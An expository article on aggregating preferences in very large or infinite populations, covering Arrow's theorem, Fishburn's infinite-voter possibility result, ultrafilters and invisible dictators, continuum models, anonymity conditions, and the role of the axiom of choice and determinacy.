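# Aggregating the preferences of very large populations

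## Basic ideas and four models of a very large population

Social choice theory studies how a group can turn its members' differing preferences, votes or judgements into one decision or one ranking of the options. The related field of welfare economics studies when one state of society is better than another, given how well people fare in each. Both fields took their modern form in the middle of the twentieth century, and the economists who built them nearly always assumed a finite group of n people. That assumption fits a committee better than it fits a national electorate or the users of a popular AI system, where no single member makes a noticeable difference. It may be false for future generations, since the line of generations need not have a last member. Theorists therefore also work with infinite populations, for which they have to rewrite several definitions that work well for committees.

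### Preferences and utilities

A preference ordering is a ranking of alternatives, with ties allowed. It is complete, meaning that the person can compare any two alternatives. It is also transitive, meaning that someone who ranks x at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, also ranks x at least as high as z. A profile gives every person's ordering, and for a finite group it is a list of orderings.

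Economists often represent an ordering by a utility function, which assigns a number to each alternative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* classifies utility by which changes to the numbers preserve the information in them. Utility is ordinal if any change that keeps the numbers in the same order preserves this information, so that 1, 2, 3 and 1, 2, 300 represent the same preferences. It is cardinal if only a change of unit and zero point does so (replacing u with αu + β, where α is positive), as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. With cardinal utility, it is meaningful to say that a person's gain from z to y is twice their gain from y to x.

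Neither kind yet permits a comparison between people. Suppose Ann gets 1 from option a and 0 from b, while Ben gets 0 from a and 1 from b. The totals tie. If each person has a private scale, multiplying Ben's numbers by ten changes nothing about Ben, but b then wins by ten to one. Adding utilities therefore requires a common unit across people, but not a common zero. Other judgements require comparing levels instead. Pattanaik's *Social Welfare Function* gives an example in which two people divide 100 units of a resource, first 98 to 2 and then 97 to 3. Someone might favour the change because the richer person is still better off afterwards. Anyone who holds that welfare levels cannot be compared between people cannot use that reason.

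### Two things called a social welfare function

Abram Bergson introduced the "social welfare function" in 1938 and Paul Samuelson developed it in 1947. Their function W attaches a number to each social state, and a higher number means a better state. In the version that depends on people's utilities alone,

W = F(U₁, …, Uₙ).

In 1951 Kenneth Arrow also used the name "welfare function" for a rule that takes a profile of orderings and returns one social ordering. The two uses of the name caused a long quarrel. It is clearer to call Arrow's rule an aggregation rule and to keep "welfare function" for a function that scores an outcome by people's welfare levels in it.

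Bergson meant his function to express one person's considered view of what is good for society, whereas Arrow had in mind a constitution, a procedure for reconciling everybody's views. Pattanaik illustrates the difference with a person who says that a complete ban on smoking in public places is better than a partial one, and whose reason is that 99% of the population think so. This may be a good enough reason for society to choose the complete ban, but it is an odd defence of a personal judgement about welfare, which we expect to rest on something besides other people's opinions.

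Samuelson also held that Arrow's results could not affect the Bergson function, because it needs only the profile that actually obtains. With three people and three alternatives, each person has 13 possible orderings, so there are 13³ = 2,197 profiles, and Samuelson insisted that Bergson needed just one of them. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2005), in *The news of the death of welfare economics is greatly exaggerated*, call this objection a red herring. The actual profile could be any of the 2,197, so a method for deriving a social ordering from it is in effect a method for every profile. They argue that the real disagreement is over whether the social ordering at one profile should constrain the ordering at another. They agree with Samuelson that welfare economics survives Arrow's theorem, but reject this argument for it.

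### Arrow's theorem for a finite group

Arrow asked which aggregation rules satisfy a short set of conditions. In the usual modern statement there are five:

- Universal domain: the rule works for every logically possible profile of orderings.
- Ordering: the social ranking is always complete and transitive.
- The weak Pareto condition: if everyone strictly prefers x to y, so does society.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the social ranking of x and y depends only on how people rank x and y.
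- Non-dictatorship: there is no single person whose strict preferences always become society's, whatever everybody else prefers.

Arrow proved that for a finite group of two or more people and at least three alternatives, no aggregation rule satisfies all five.

Familiar rules each violate at least one condition. Pairwise majority voting violates the ordering condition. If a third of the people rank x over y over z, a third y over z over x, and a third z over x over y, then two-thirds majorities prefer x to y, y to z and z to x. This is called a Condorcet cycle, after the eighteenth-century theorist who described it. The Borda count, which gives an alternative more points the higher each person ranks it, always produces an ordering but violates independence. In Pattanaik's example, one person ranks the alternatives x, y, z and another ranks them z, y, x. With 3, 2 and 1 points for first,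 second and third place, x and z tie at four each. The second person then moves y to the bottom, giving z, x, y. Neither person has changed how they rank x against z, but x now leads z by five points to four.

Non-dictatorship is a very weak condition. A rule that gives one shareholder 49 votes and 51 others one vote each satisfies it. Anonymity goes further by requiring the social ranking to stay the same when people swap orderings. In a finite group with at least two members, anonymity rules out a dictator, because the result would change if the dictator swapped orderings with someone who disagreed. In an infinite group, the link between the two conditions depends on which swaps anonymity covers.

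A stronger version of the weak Pareto condition also covers cases where some people are indifferent. Under this version, society prefers x to y if at least one person does and nobody prefers y to x, and society is indifferent between them if everyone is. Most people would readily accept both versions for a committee.

### The same electorate written four ways

Suppose 60% of a population prefer a to b and the other 40% prefer b to a. Theorists have four main ways to model such a population.

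| Model | The people | The 60–40 split | Weight of one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large finite number | 1, 2, …, 1,000,000 | Persons 1 to 600,000 prefer a; the rest prefer b | One millionth |
| Countably infinite list | 1, 2, 3, … without end | Numbers ending in 1 to 6 prefer a; those ending in 7, 8, 9 or 0 prefer b | No equal weights add up to 1 |
| Continuum population | Every point from 0 to 1 | Points below 0.6 prefer a; the rest prefer b | Zero |
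| Distribution over types | None; only preference types | Type "a over b" has probability 0.6, type "b over a" 0.4 | None appears |

The finite model is closest to the facts, and in it one vote can still break a tie, but it does not allow the population to change. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, an aggregation rule in the standard sense is defined for a fixed set of individuals, so majority rule for two people and majority rule for three are different mathematical objects. Strictly speaking, even a single birth requires a new rule. The finite model is also unwieldy for large populations. With six possible strict rankings of three alternatives, a million people generate 6 to the power of 1,000,000 profiles. Peleg and Peters (2010), in *Consistent voting systems with a continuum of voters*, cite avoiding such combinatorial complexity as one of their reasons for not using the finite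 model.

A countably infinite list is the natural choice for an open-ended sequence of generations. The table calls its profile a 60–40 split, but that description depends on the order of the list. Six of the first ten people prefer a, as do sixty of the first hundred, and the share settles at 0.6 further down the list. Mathematicians call this limit the asymptotic density of the group. Fey (2002), in *May's Theorem with an Infinite Population*, uses it to define a majority when both sides are infinite. Counting alone cannot do this, because every third number can be paired one to one with the numbers left over. Some groups, however, have no density. Fey describes a group made of ever longer blocks (person 2, then 5 to 8, then 17 to 32, and so on) whose share keeps swinging between one third and two thirds. It is also impossible to give everyone on the list the same weight and have the weights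 add up to 1, because the total is infinite if each weight is positive and zero if each weight is zero.

### Measure, null sets and atoms

The continuum population avoids the problem by giving weights to groups directly instead of adding up the weights of individuals. The people are the points of the interval from 0 to 1, and the weight of a group is its length. The people between 0.2 and 0.5 weigh 0.3, and the whole population weighs 1. This rule is a measure, which means that the combined weight of any list of separate groups, even an endless one, is the sum of their weights.

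A single point has length zero and therefore weight zero. The same is true of any finite group of points, and of any group that could be written out as a list, even an endless one. For example, the fractions between 0 and 1 have total weight zero, although every stretch of the interval contains infinitely many of them. A group of weight zero is called a null set, and "almost everyone" means everyone except a null set. Having 99% of the population is not enough, because the remaining 1% has weight 0.01.

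An atom is a group with positive weight that contains no part of smaller positive weight. The simplest atom is a single person with positive weight. In an electorate of a million, each voter is an atom of weight one millionth. The interval has no atoms, since one can always cut a stretch of positive length in half. Any measure space without atoms could represent the population, but the interval is the most convenient.

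Some economists model a very large population as a continuum, with each person a point on a line, even though real people are separate and finite in number. Aumann (1964), in *Markets with a Continuum of Traders*, gave the argument that persuaded many. Economists define perfect competition as a market in which each trader's influence on prices is negligible. With finitely many traders, each trader's influence may be small but is not zero, so the standard models were inconsistent with their own assumption. A continuum removes the inconsistency because totals become integrals, and changing a function at one point doesn't change its integral. Voting theorists adopted the same reasoning. Peleg and Peters, for example, use a continuum of voters because a single voter in a national election has negligible influence on the outcome.

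The core of a market is the set of allocations that no group of traders can improve on for all its members by trading only among themselves. Aumann proved that with a continuum of traders, the core is exactly the set of allocations that market prices can produce. In finite markets the core usually contains other allocations too, but Gérard Debreu and Herbert Scarf had already shown that these disappear as the number of traders of each type grows. The infinite model therefore describes the limit of large finite markets, which is the best kind of evidence that a continuum is a fair idealisation. Not every infinite-population result has such support. Litak (2018), in *Infinite Populations, Choice and Determinacy*, argues that social choice theorists need a criterion for when using infinite populations is justified.

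The continuum removes the influence of individuals by design, which is a mistake where some individuals do matter. For markets with participants like General Motors, his own example, Aumann recommended a mixed model, with a few atoms among the points. A continuum also requires that the people who prefer a to b form a group that has a length, and some subsets of the interval are too irregular to have one. Aumann thought such sets too pathological to occur in economics. Within that restriction, Arrow's question also makes sense for a continuum. Kirman and Sondermann (1972), in *Arrow's theorem, many agents, and invisible dictators*, pioneered the study of it with a measure space of agents.

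### Shares without people

The fourth model keeps only the share of the population that holds each ordering. Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, shows how to obtain it from the others. Gendler records how many voters hold each possible ranking, by count in a finite electorate or by measure in a continuum of total weight 1. Dividing the counts by the size of the electorate turns them into shares. Gendler defines an anonymous rule as one that depends only on these counts or measures. With three alternatives and no ties, a million orderings reduce to six numbers.

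Many rules carry over almost unchanged. For example, Gendler (2024), in *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda*, writes the Borda rule as a sum of points over voters when there are finitely many and as an integral when there are infinitely many. One can also read the shares as probabilities, so that 0.6 is the chance that a randomly drawn person prefers a. This reading makes the distribution the natural model for anyone who works from a sample.

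Dividing by population size loses some information. A rule with a quorum, say one that adopts a only if at least a hundred people support it, gives different answers for 6 supporters out of 10 and 600,000 out of a million, but the share is 60% in both cases. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026) distinguishes its own profiles, which give the number of voters with each ordering, from the fractional profiles used in an earlier framework by Brandl and colleagues. A distribution over preference types also omits who holds each preference, which is a larger loss. The economist Amartya Sen proposed that each person should have the final say on some private matter, such as which side they sleep on. This principle can't be stated using the distribution alone, because the distribution doesn't identify whose private matter is being decided.

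### Which people may trade places

In a finite group there is only one reasonable notion of anonymity. Gendler proves that a rule depends only on the number of voters with each ranking if and only if permuting the voters never changes the result. For infinite populations, there is more than one reasonable notion of anonymity.

Finite anonymity requires only that the outcome stay the same when finitely many people on the list trade places, so it permits some very unequal treatment. For example, a rule could follow the majority among even-numbered people, measured by density. Moving finitely many people does not change any density, so this rule satisfies finite anonymity even though it ignores half the population.

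Full anonymity, which Fey calls strong anonymity, allows any rearrangement, including ones that move infinitely many people at once. Suppose we reorder the 60–40 list so that one supporter of a is followed by nine supporters of b, and repeat this pattern forever, which is possible because both groups are infinite. Everyone is still present with the same preference, but the density of support for a has fallen from 0.6 to 0.1. A fully anonymous rule must give the same result for both lists, and also for one where every millionth person supports a. If the rule also treats the two alternatives alike, that result must be a tie.

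Fey prefers a condition in between, bounded anonymity, which came from Luc Lauwers's work. It allows a rearrangement if the fraction of the first n people who are moved beyond place n shrinks to zero as n grows. This permits swapping each odd-numbered person with the next even-numbered one, but not the reordering just described, which pushes a fixed fraction of the supporters of a ever further down the list. Lauwers (1997), in *Topological aggregation, the case of an infinite population*, found bounded anonymity compatible with both the finite version and the version for the continuum.

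On the continuum, too, allowing arbitrary rearrangements is too permissive. One can compress the interval from 0 to 0.6 into the interval from 0 to 0.1 and stretch the rest to fill the gap. This matches people to places one to one, yet it can turn 60% support into 10%. The sensible version therefore allows only rearrangements that preserve measure, so that every group keeps its total weight. Gendler's condition, that only the weight behind each ranking counts, is slightly stronger. It treats a unanimous population and a population with one dissenter alike, because both have weights 1 and 0, although no rearrangement turns one into the other.

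### Where the finite definitions give way

On an infinite list of people, the sum of welfare may diverge, and its sign can depend on the order of the list. If every supporter of a gains one unit of welfare from a and every supporter of b loses one, the total for a million people is 200,000 and the average is 0.2. On the continuum, the integral is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. On the infinite list, the running total is 2 after ten people, 20 after a hundred, and grows without limit. Reordering the list so that one supporter of a precedes every nine supporters of b makes the running total tend to minus infinity.

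A single person may also have zero weight. If one person in a continuum goes from misery to bliss, total welfare, calculated as an integral, does not change. This also weakens Arrow's ban on dictators, which excludes rule by any one individual but not rule by groups of arbitrarily small weight. Theorists study this possibility using families of "large" groups called ultrafilters.

On a continuum, a condition about what "everyone" prefers may have to become one about what "almost everyone" prefers. Suppose a rule looks only at shares, as Gendler's anonymity requires, and follows unanimous preferences. It must then also override a single dissenter, or even countably many, because the shares are the same as under unanimity. No such rule can satisfy the stronger Pareto condition. If one person prefers a to b and everyone else is indifferent, strong Pareto ranks a above b. But the shares are the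 same as when everyone is indifferent, and in that case strong Pareto requires a tie. The theorist therefore has to give up some anonymity or count a preference only when a group of positive weight holds it. The survey *Intergenerational equity and infinite-population ethics* traces most of the impossibility results for infinite populations to this kind of conflict between Pareto and anonymity.

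## Arrow's theorem with infinitely many voters

Arrow's theorem holds only when the number of voters is finite. In 1970 Peter Fishburn showed that with infinitely many voters and finitely many alternatives, some aggregation rules satisfy all five of Arrow's conditions. In *Arrow's theorem, ultrafilters, and reverse mathematics*, Eastaugh (2023) suggests sharing the credit with Julian Blau, who apparently knew the result by 1960 but never published his proof.

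Two years after Fishburn, Alan Kirman and Dieter Sondermann explained in *Arrow's theorem, many agents, and invisible dictators* where such rules come from, which makes the rules look much less attractive. They asked which groups can get their way under a given rule. Their argument is the same for a committee, an infinite list of people and a continuum until the end, where it matters whether the population is finite.

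### Which groups get their way

A decisive coalition is a group whose unanimous strict preference becomes society's preference, whatever everybody else wants. A dictator is a decisive coalition with one member. The weak Pareto condition makes the whole population decisive. A decisive coalition stays decisive when more people join it, because if everyone in the larger group agrees, so does everyone in the original coalition.

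Suppose there are at least three alternatives and a rule satisfies universal domain, ordering, weak Pareto and independence. The proof uses no assumption about dictators or the number of people.

Under such a rule, power over one pair of alternatives turns out to be power over every pair. Suppose that in some profile all the members of a coalition C strictly prefer x to y, everyone else strictly prefers y to x, and society ranks x above y. To see what follows, bring in a third alternative, z. Let the members of C rank x first, y second and z third. Let everyone else put y above both x and z, and rank x against z however they like. Then:

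- Society ranks x above y, because people compare x and y just as they did in C's earlier victory, and by independence nothing else matters.
- Society ranks y above z, by weak Pareto, because everyone does.
- Society therefore ranks x above z, by transitivity.

The people outside C were free to hold any view about x and z, so whenever the members of C prefer x to z, society does too, and C is decisive for x over z. A similar profile, where members of C rank z, x, y and everyone else puts both z and y above x, shows that C is decisive for z over y. Each of these steps replaces one alternative in the pair, and repeating them reaches every pair. For example, "x over y" leads to "x over z", then to "y over z", and then to "y over x". A coalition that prevails on one pair against unanimous opposition is therefore decisive for every pair.

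Now suppose that A and B are both decisive coalitions. The people who belong to both of them are decisive as well. Konieczny (2013), in *Applications of Ultrafilters in Ergodic Theory and Combinatorial Number Theory*, proves this with a profile in which three groups form a Condorcet cycle:

| Group | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| In both A and B | x, z, y |
| In A only | y, x, z |
| In B only | z, y, x |
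| In neither | y, then x and z in any order |

Everyone in A prefers x to z and everyone in B prefers z to y, so society has both preferences and, by transitivity, ranks x above y. The people in both coalitions prefer x to y, and everyone else prefers y to x. The people in both have therefore won against unanimous opposition, which makes them decisive. The coalitions must overlap, because otherwise everyone would prefer y to x and weak Pareto would put y above x. Konieczny also assumes that moving an alternative up people's rankings never harms it, but the argument about a single victory makes that assumption unnecessary.

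Finally, if we divide the population into a coalition C and everyone else, exactly one of the two sides is decisive. They cannot both be decisive, because they might have opposite preferences. To show that at least one is decisive, suppose the members of C rank x first, z second and y third, while everyone else ranks y first, x second and z third. Everyone prefers x to z, so society does too. If society ranks x above y, then C has won against unanimous opposition and is decisive. If it does not, society ranks y at least as high as x, and therefore above z. Everyone outside C prefers y to z and everyone in C prefers z to y, so the outsiders have won against unanimous opposition and are decisive.

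Mathematicians call a family of groups with these properties an ultrafilter, and think of its members as the "large" groups. By the Kirman–Sondermann theorem, the decisive coalitions form an ultrafilter under any rule that satisfies the four conditions. Several people found versions of this theorem. Bossert and Suzumura (2009), in *Decisive coalitions and coherence properties*, also credit a 1976 paper by Bengt Hansson, and Eisermann (2018), in *Arrovian Juntas*, thinks Georges Guilbaud had essentially discovered it in 1952, a year after Arrow's book.

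The argument about the two sides concentrates power, and it works only because society must always have a complete ranking. Eisermann studies rules that may leave two alternatives unranked. Under the simplest of them, society ranks x at least as high as y only if everyone does, and only the whole population is decisive. The drawback is that two people who disagree are enough to leave x and y unranked.

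### Splitting the population

If a decisive coalition is split into two parts, P and Q, one of them is decisive. Bossert and Suzumura derive this from the properties above. If P is not decisive, then the coalition of everyone outside P is. Q is the overlap of that coalition and the original one, and the overlap of two decisive coalitions is decisive, so Q is decisive.

The world's population of about 8 billion is decisive when everyone agrees. We can split it into two halves, keep the decisive half, and split that again. Ten splits leave fewer than 8 million people, and twenty leave about 7,600. After 33 splits only one person remains, because 2³³ is about 8.6 billion. That person is a dictator, which proves Arrow's theorem. The rule determines which half is decisive, and every sequence of splits ends at the same person, however we draw the halves.

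With infinitely many people, the splitting may never end. An ultrafilter is principal if it consists of all the groups that contain one particular person, and free otherwise. Every ultrafilter on a finite set is principal. Infinite sets also have free ultrafilters, although proving this requires some form of the axiom of choice. A free ultrafilter contains no finite group, since repeatedly splitting a finite group would lead to a single person. It therefore contains every group that leaves out only finitely many people.

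Fishburn's possibility theorem follows quickly. Three alternatives have 13 possible orderings, so any profile sorts the population into at most 13 groups. Takayama and Yokotani (2014), in *Serial Dictatorship with Infinitely Many Agents*, point out that exactly one of these groups belongs to a given ultrafilter. If society adopts that group's ordering, the result is complete and transitive because it is somebody's ordering. If everyone prefers x to y, so does the chosen group, so the rule satisfies weak Pareto. It satisfies independence because society prefers x to y exactly when the people who do form a group in the ultrafilter, regardless of how anyone ranks the third alternative. If the ultrafilter is free, there is no dictator, because everyone else together can overrule any one person.

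This rule always adopts the full ranking of some group, without compromise, and the group may be a small part of the population. In the endless list described earlier, people whose numbers end in 1 to 6 prefer a, and the other 40% prefer b. Exactly one of the ten final digits marks a decisive coalition. If it is 8, society prefers b, even though 60% prefer a. Among the people whose numbers end in 8, one of the ten groups with the same last two digits is also decisive, and it makes up 1% of the list. Within that group, one of the ten groups with the same last three digits is decisive, and it makes up 0.1%. Repeating this never singles out one person, because every one of these groups is infinite.

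François Maniquet and Philippe Mongin proved a dictatorship theorem in 2016 for people who sort objects into categories instead of ranking them. *Classification Aggregation with Multiple Memberships* (2026) shows that their theorem, like Arrow's, holds if and only if the population is finite. For an infinite population, a free ultrafilter again gives a non-dictatorial rule.

### Ruling groups of any size

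The proof also works for a continuum of voters. Each coalition must then be a measurable set, meaning one with a well-defined length, but each profile in the proof involves only a few such sets.

If we divide the interval from 0 to 1 into a thousand equal pieces, exactly one piece is decisive, and it contains 0.001 of the population. Exactly one is also decisive if we divide the interval into a million. After 33 halvings, the decisive group is less than one 8-billionth of the population, a smaller share than one person is of humanity. With finitely many voters, the halving ends at a single voter. In the continuum, the group still contains as many points as the entire interval, and the halving can continue forever.

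Ruling out dictators therefore achieves very little in a continuum. Kirman and Sondermann considered a stronger condition, coalitional non-dictatorship, which sets a lower bound on the weight of a decisive coalition. Cato (2021) reports in *Preference aggregation and atoms in measures* that they showed no aggregation rule satisfies weak Pareto, independence and coalitional non-dictatorship in a society without atoms. The proof is the cutting argument. If the bound is one thousandth, cutting the population into two thousand equal pieces gives a decisive piece whose weight is below the bound.

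A decisive coalition can have zero weight, as it does if the rule copies the preferences of the person at 0.3. Theorists usually exclude this by assuming that a rule ignores null sets. *Generic Impossibility of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (Noguchi, 2010) shows that a null set then cannot be decisive. If everyone in the null set prefers x to y and everyone else prefers y to x, the rule has to treat the profile as unanimous support for y. So every decisive coalition has positive weight, but there is no smallest one.

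If each half is a stretch of the interval, the decisive stretches shrink towards a single point, perhaps 0.3. The person at 0.3 is not a dictator, because that person has weight zero and the rule ignores them. Every decisive stretch remains decisive without them. There are decisive groups as close to 0.3 as one likes, but no individual is decisive.

### Invisible dictators

Kirman and Sondermann called the missing ruler an "invisible dictator". The idea resembles filling the gaps between fractions on the number line. The fractions 1, 1.4, 1.41, 1.414 and so on approach the square root of 2, which is not a fraction, so mathematicians add it as a new point. Similarly, one can add an ideal member to the society for each free ultrafilter. In any profile, this member has the same ordering as a large group of real people. Every rule that satisfies weak Pareto and independence then has a dictator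 in the enlarged society, either a real person or one of the added members.

Menon (2016), in *Differentiating Infinite Voting Populations using Ultrafilters*, cites a 1937 theorem showing that an endless list of people numbered 1, 2, 3, … has 2^(2^ℵ₀) added points, where ℵ₀ is the number of people on the list. This is far more than the number of points in a continuum.

Real people approximate the ideal members. Suppose that society decides a hundred issues, each with three alternatives, by copying the ordering of whichever group is large. For each issue, the people who agree with society form a decisive coalition. The hundred coalitions overlap in another decisive coalition, which has infinitely many members when the ultrafilter is free. So in any finite series of decisions, infinitely many people get exactly what they want every time. None of them is a dictator, because society overrules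 each of them in some other profile.

One can also build the rule as a limit of dictatorships. The first rule in a sequence copies person 1, the second copies person 2, and so on. For each profile, the limit rule returns the ordering that a large group of these rules return, where the ultrafilter determines which groups are large. The limit rule has no dictator, although every rule in the sequence has one. *Social Choice with Infinite Populations* (1997) describes a different but related construction. Its rule copies the last person on the list when the population is finite, but has no dictator when the population is infinite because there is no last person.

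Arrow's conditions do not determine what happens when the dictator is indifferent. Eisermann shows that for a finite group, adding the stronger Pareto condition produces a hierarchy in which the second person decides when the first is indifferent, the third decides when the first two are, and so on. For n people, this leaves exactly n! rules, one for each ordering of the people. Takayama and Yokotani extend the idea of a hierarchy to infinite populations in the closely related setting of rules that choose a set of winners. Their hierarchy consists of ultrafilters and can include a series of invisible dictators.

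### Blocs that vote as one

Some populations fall between a crowd of negligible individuals and a small committee. Eastaugh quotes a remark by Norbert Schmitz that measure spaces with atoms can represent economies with religious or regional groups, or with powerful companies and political parties. An atom is a set of positive weight that has no part of smaller positive weight. Any profile sorts people into finitely many groups according to their orderings, and an atom cannot divide its weight between two of these groups. Its members therefore all hold the same ordering, apart from a null set, so atoms are a natural model of blocs that vote as one.

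Suppose a party has 30% of the population, a church 20% and a company 10%. Each is an atom, and the other 40% are a continuum of unaffiliated people. Exactly one of these four groups is decisive. If it is the party, the splitting stops there. Noguchi calls such a smallest decisive group a dictatorial coalition, and proves that a society of finitely many atoms always has exactly one, which is Arrow's theorem with blocs in place of people. If the unaffiliated 40% are decisive, the splitting continues among them without end, as it does on the interval.

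Atoms therefore make it possible to satisfy coalitional non-dictatorship, though in an unappealing way. If the company is decisive, every other decisive coalition must include almost all of it, so no decisive coalition weighs less than 0.1. The rule meets a lower bound of 0.1 by giving a tenth of the population complete power over the rest. Raising the bound above 0.3 would exclude all three blocs and restore the impossibility.

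### Did Fishburn refute Arrow?

Arrow's theorem is about finite groups, and it remains true of them. Fishburn showed that Arrow's conditions can all be satisfied together when the group is infinite.

Defenders of the escape can answer talk of invisible dictators as Bossert and Suzumura do, by arguing that nobody in these infinite societies meets the definition of a dictator. Describing the decisive coalitions in an enlarged space can reveal something that looks like a dictator, but this does not make the original rule dictatorial. Such rules are also numerous. Noguchi reports Hansson's result that, for an infinite population and finitely many alternatives, there are as many aggregation rules with invisible dictators as there are rules satisfying Arrow's other conditions altogether. Takayama and Yokotani add that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, the best-known impossibility theorem about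 strategic voting, also fails for infinite societies.

This defence relies on the narrowest reading of non-dictatorship. People object to dictators mostly because a dictatorship treats people unequally, and rules like Fishburn's do that too. Suppose that odd-numbered people prefer a to b and even-numbered people prefer b to a. One of the two groups is decisive. If it is the odd-numbered group, society prefers a. If person 1 then swaps preferences with person 2, person 3 with person 4, and so on, society switches to b, although each alternative has the same support as before. The rule therefore violates full anonymity, and even the bounded anonymity that Fey prefers. Swapping the left and right halves of the interval has the same effect with a continuum of voters.

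Mihara (1997), in *Anonymity and Neutrality in Arrow's Theorem with Restricted Coalition Algebras*, proves that the conflict with full anonymity arises for every infinite population when the domain is unrestricted, and concludes that this strongly qualifies Fishburn's resolution. Rules like Fishburn's satisfy finite anonymity, but only because no finite group has any influence. Mihara also shows that full anonymity can be restored by admitting only profiles where the two sides of a question are never equally numerous, for instance by requiring that all but finitely many people agree about every pair of alternatives. The rule then follows the larger side. Mihara grants that this makes the problem trivial, since it excludes the disagreements that made aggregation difficult.

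The escape from dictatorship also fails if there are infinitely many alternatives and society must have a best one whenever all its members do. Number the alternatives 1, 2, 3, and so on, and suppose that person n likes alternative n best, then n − 1 and so on down to 1, followed by n + 1, n + 2 and the rest. All except the first person prefer alternative 2 to alternative 1, all except the first two prefer 3 to 2, and so on. A free ultrafilter contains each of these groups, so society ranks every alternative below the next one and has no favourite. Similar results exist in judgement aggregation, where a group combines yes-or-no judgements on connected propositions. *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments* (2026) cites a proof by Frederik Herzberg and Daniel Eckert that, under some conditions, dictatorship is inevitable there even in an infinite population.

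If an infinite population stands in for a very large electorate, finite electorates should behave more and more like it as they grow, as finite markets do with Aumann's continuum of traders. Fishburn's theorem does not meet this standard, because every rule that satisfies Arrow's other conditions has a dictator for any finite number of voters, however large. The dictator's share of the population does shrink, from a thousandth with a thousand voters to an 8-billionth with 8 billion. The continuum represents this quite accurately, with ruling groups as small as one likes. The impossibility result about coalitional non-dictatorship is therefore the better guide to large electorates.

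A population is more plausibly infinite if it includes an endless sequence of future generations, but the rule looks worst in that case. If each generation is finite, the people who will live during the next million years form a finite group, and a free ultrafilter contains no finite group. Suppose that all of them prefer x to y and everyone who lives later prefers y to x. Then society prefers y to x, and the same is true if we replace a million years with any longer finite period.

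## Whether a non-dictatorial rule for infinitely many voters can be written down

Fishburn proved that non-dictatorial rules exist for infinite populations, but he gave no example of one. The decisive coalitions of such a rule form a free ultrafilter, so an example would have to specify, for every group of people on an infinite list, whether that group or everyone else is decisive. A finite group is never decisive, so a group that leaves out only finitely many people always is. But Arrow's conditions don't determine whether the even-numbered or the odd-numbered people are decisive, and they leave the same choice open for uncountably many other groups.

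The obvious ways to define a decisive group fail. Suppose a group is decisive if its density in the list is more than half. Then the people whose numbers end in 1 to 6 are decisive, and so are those whose numbers end in 5 to 9 or 0. Their overlap should be decisive too, but it contains only the numbers ending in 5 or 6, a fifth of the list. Raising the threshold to 100% solves this problem, but then neither the even-numbered nor the odd-numbered people are decisive, although one of the two groups should be.

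### The axiom of choice

*Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (Hall, 2022) sketches the usual proof that free ultrafilters exist. The proof starts with the family of all groups that leave out only finitely many people. It then adds more groups, keeping the overlap of any two members in the family and the empty group out of it. Zorn's lemma guarantees that some family of this kind cannot grow any further, and such a family is an ultrafilter. The proof does not show whether the group of even-numbered people is in it.

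Zorn's lemma is equivalent to the axiom of choice, the axiom that for any collection of non-empty sets there is a function that picks one member from each. The axiom is unnecessary when a rule specifies which member to pick. Bertrand Russell illustrated this with a man who has infinitely many pairs of boots and of socks. The rule "take the left boot" selects one boot from every pair. The two socks in a pair are alike, so no such rule is available for them, but under the axiom a selection of one sock from every pair still exists.

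ZF consists of the standard axioms of set theory without the axiom of choice, and ZFC is ZF with that axiom added. One cannot prove in ZF that free ultrafilters exist. So nobody can write down a definition and prove in ZF that it describes a free ultrafilter, because that would prove that one exists.

Eastaugh shows that, over ZF, Fishburn's theorem is equivalent to the statement that every infinite set has a free ultrafilter. One can derive each from the other by the constructions already described, using only the axioms of ZF. Any proof of the theorem therefore needs an assumption at least as strong as the ultrafilter statement. It does not need the full axiom of choice, however, because the ultrafilter statement is strictly weaker.

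### Infinite societies without the axiom of choice

Brunner and Mihara (2000), in *Arrow's Theorem, Weglorz' Models and the Axiom of Choice*, call a population "Arrow finite" if every rule that satisfies Arrow's other conditions is dictatorial. If every infinite set has a free ultrafilter, the Arrow finite populations are just the finite ones. Without the axiom of choice, an infinite population can also be Arrow finite, a result they credit to H. J. Skala.

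They study this in models of set theory that contain only sufficiently symmetric objects. A rule passes their test if one can divide the people into finitely many observable classes so that rearranging people within the classes never changes the outcome. They regard this as a minimal requirement for describing a rule in terms of coalitions that someone could observe. If every coalition is observable and every rearrangement within a class is allowed, all non-dictatorial rules fail. This is because one of the classes must be decisive and infinite, and swapping two equally large halves of it can reverse the outcome, as swapping the odd- and even-numbered people did earlier.

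The test is stricter than requiring that someone can specify the rule, because some rules that are easy to write down also fail it. One is an endless version of the hierarchy described earlier, in which each person breaks the ties left by the people before them. This rule treats infinitely many people differently from one another, so finitely many classes cannot describe it.

Litak proves that in ZF with the axiom of determinacy, every rule for a countable electorate that satisfies weak Pareto and independence is dictatorial. The axiom concerns games in which two players take turns naming whole numbers forever, and the player who starts wins if the resulting infinite sequence belongs to a fixed set. Under the axiom, one of the players has a winning strategy in every such game, which contradicts the axiom of choice.

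The proof assumes that a non-dictatorial rule exists and uses it to define a game. The players take turns claiming finite groups of unclaimed voters, and the first player wins if the voters she claims over the whole game form a decisive coalition. Adding or removing finitely many voters never changes whether a coalition is decisive.

- If the starter had a winning strategy, her opponent could use it too. He would ignore her opening move, except that he would skip any voters she had already taken. His coalition would also be decisive, but two coalitions with no members in common cannot both be decisive.
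- If the opponent had a winning strategy, he could also pick up leftover voters so that every voter is eventually claimed. His coalition would then be decisive, because hers is not. But the starter could use the same strategy by pretending that he had opened the game by claiming nobody.

Neither player has a winning strategy, which contradicts the axiom.

This result matters even to people who accept the axiom of choice. Set theorists have shown that if certain very large infinite sets exist, determinacy holds in L(R), the smallest model of ZF that contains all the ordinals and real numbers. In that case, no rule in L(R) for a countable electorate meets all of Arrow's conditions, and L(R) includes every rule that one could define from real numbers by ordinary means.

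Litak proposes that results about infinite populations should be compatible with both the axiom of choice and the axiom of determinacy. Litak does not want economists to replace choice with determinacy, which is no more constructive because it does not reveal which player has the winning strategy. The compatibility test is meant to enforce a principle Litak takes from the economist Werner Hildenbrand, that anyone who uses an idealised infinite model must show that we can learn something about finite populations from it. Fishburn's theorem fails the test, as do some complete rankings of endless streams of welfare, which *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set* shows to be non-constructive too. Passing the test is not enough to justify a result, however, because some uncountable populations have free ultrafilters even under determinacy.

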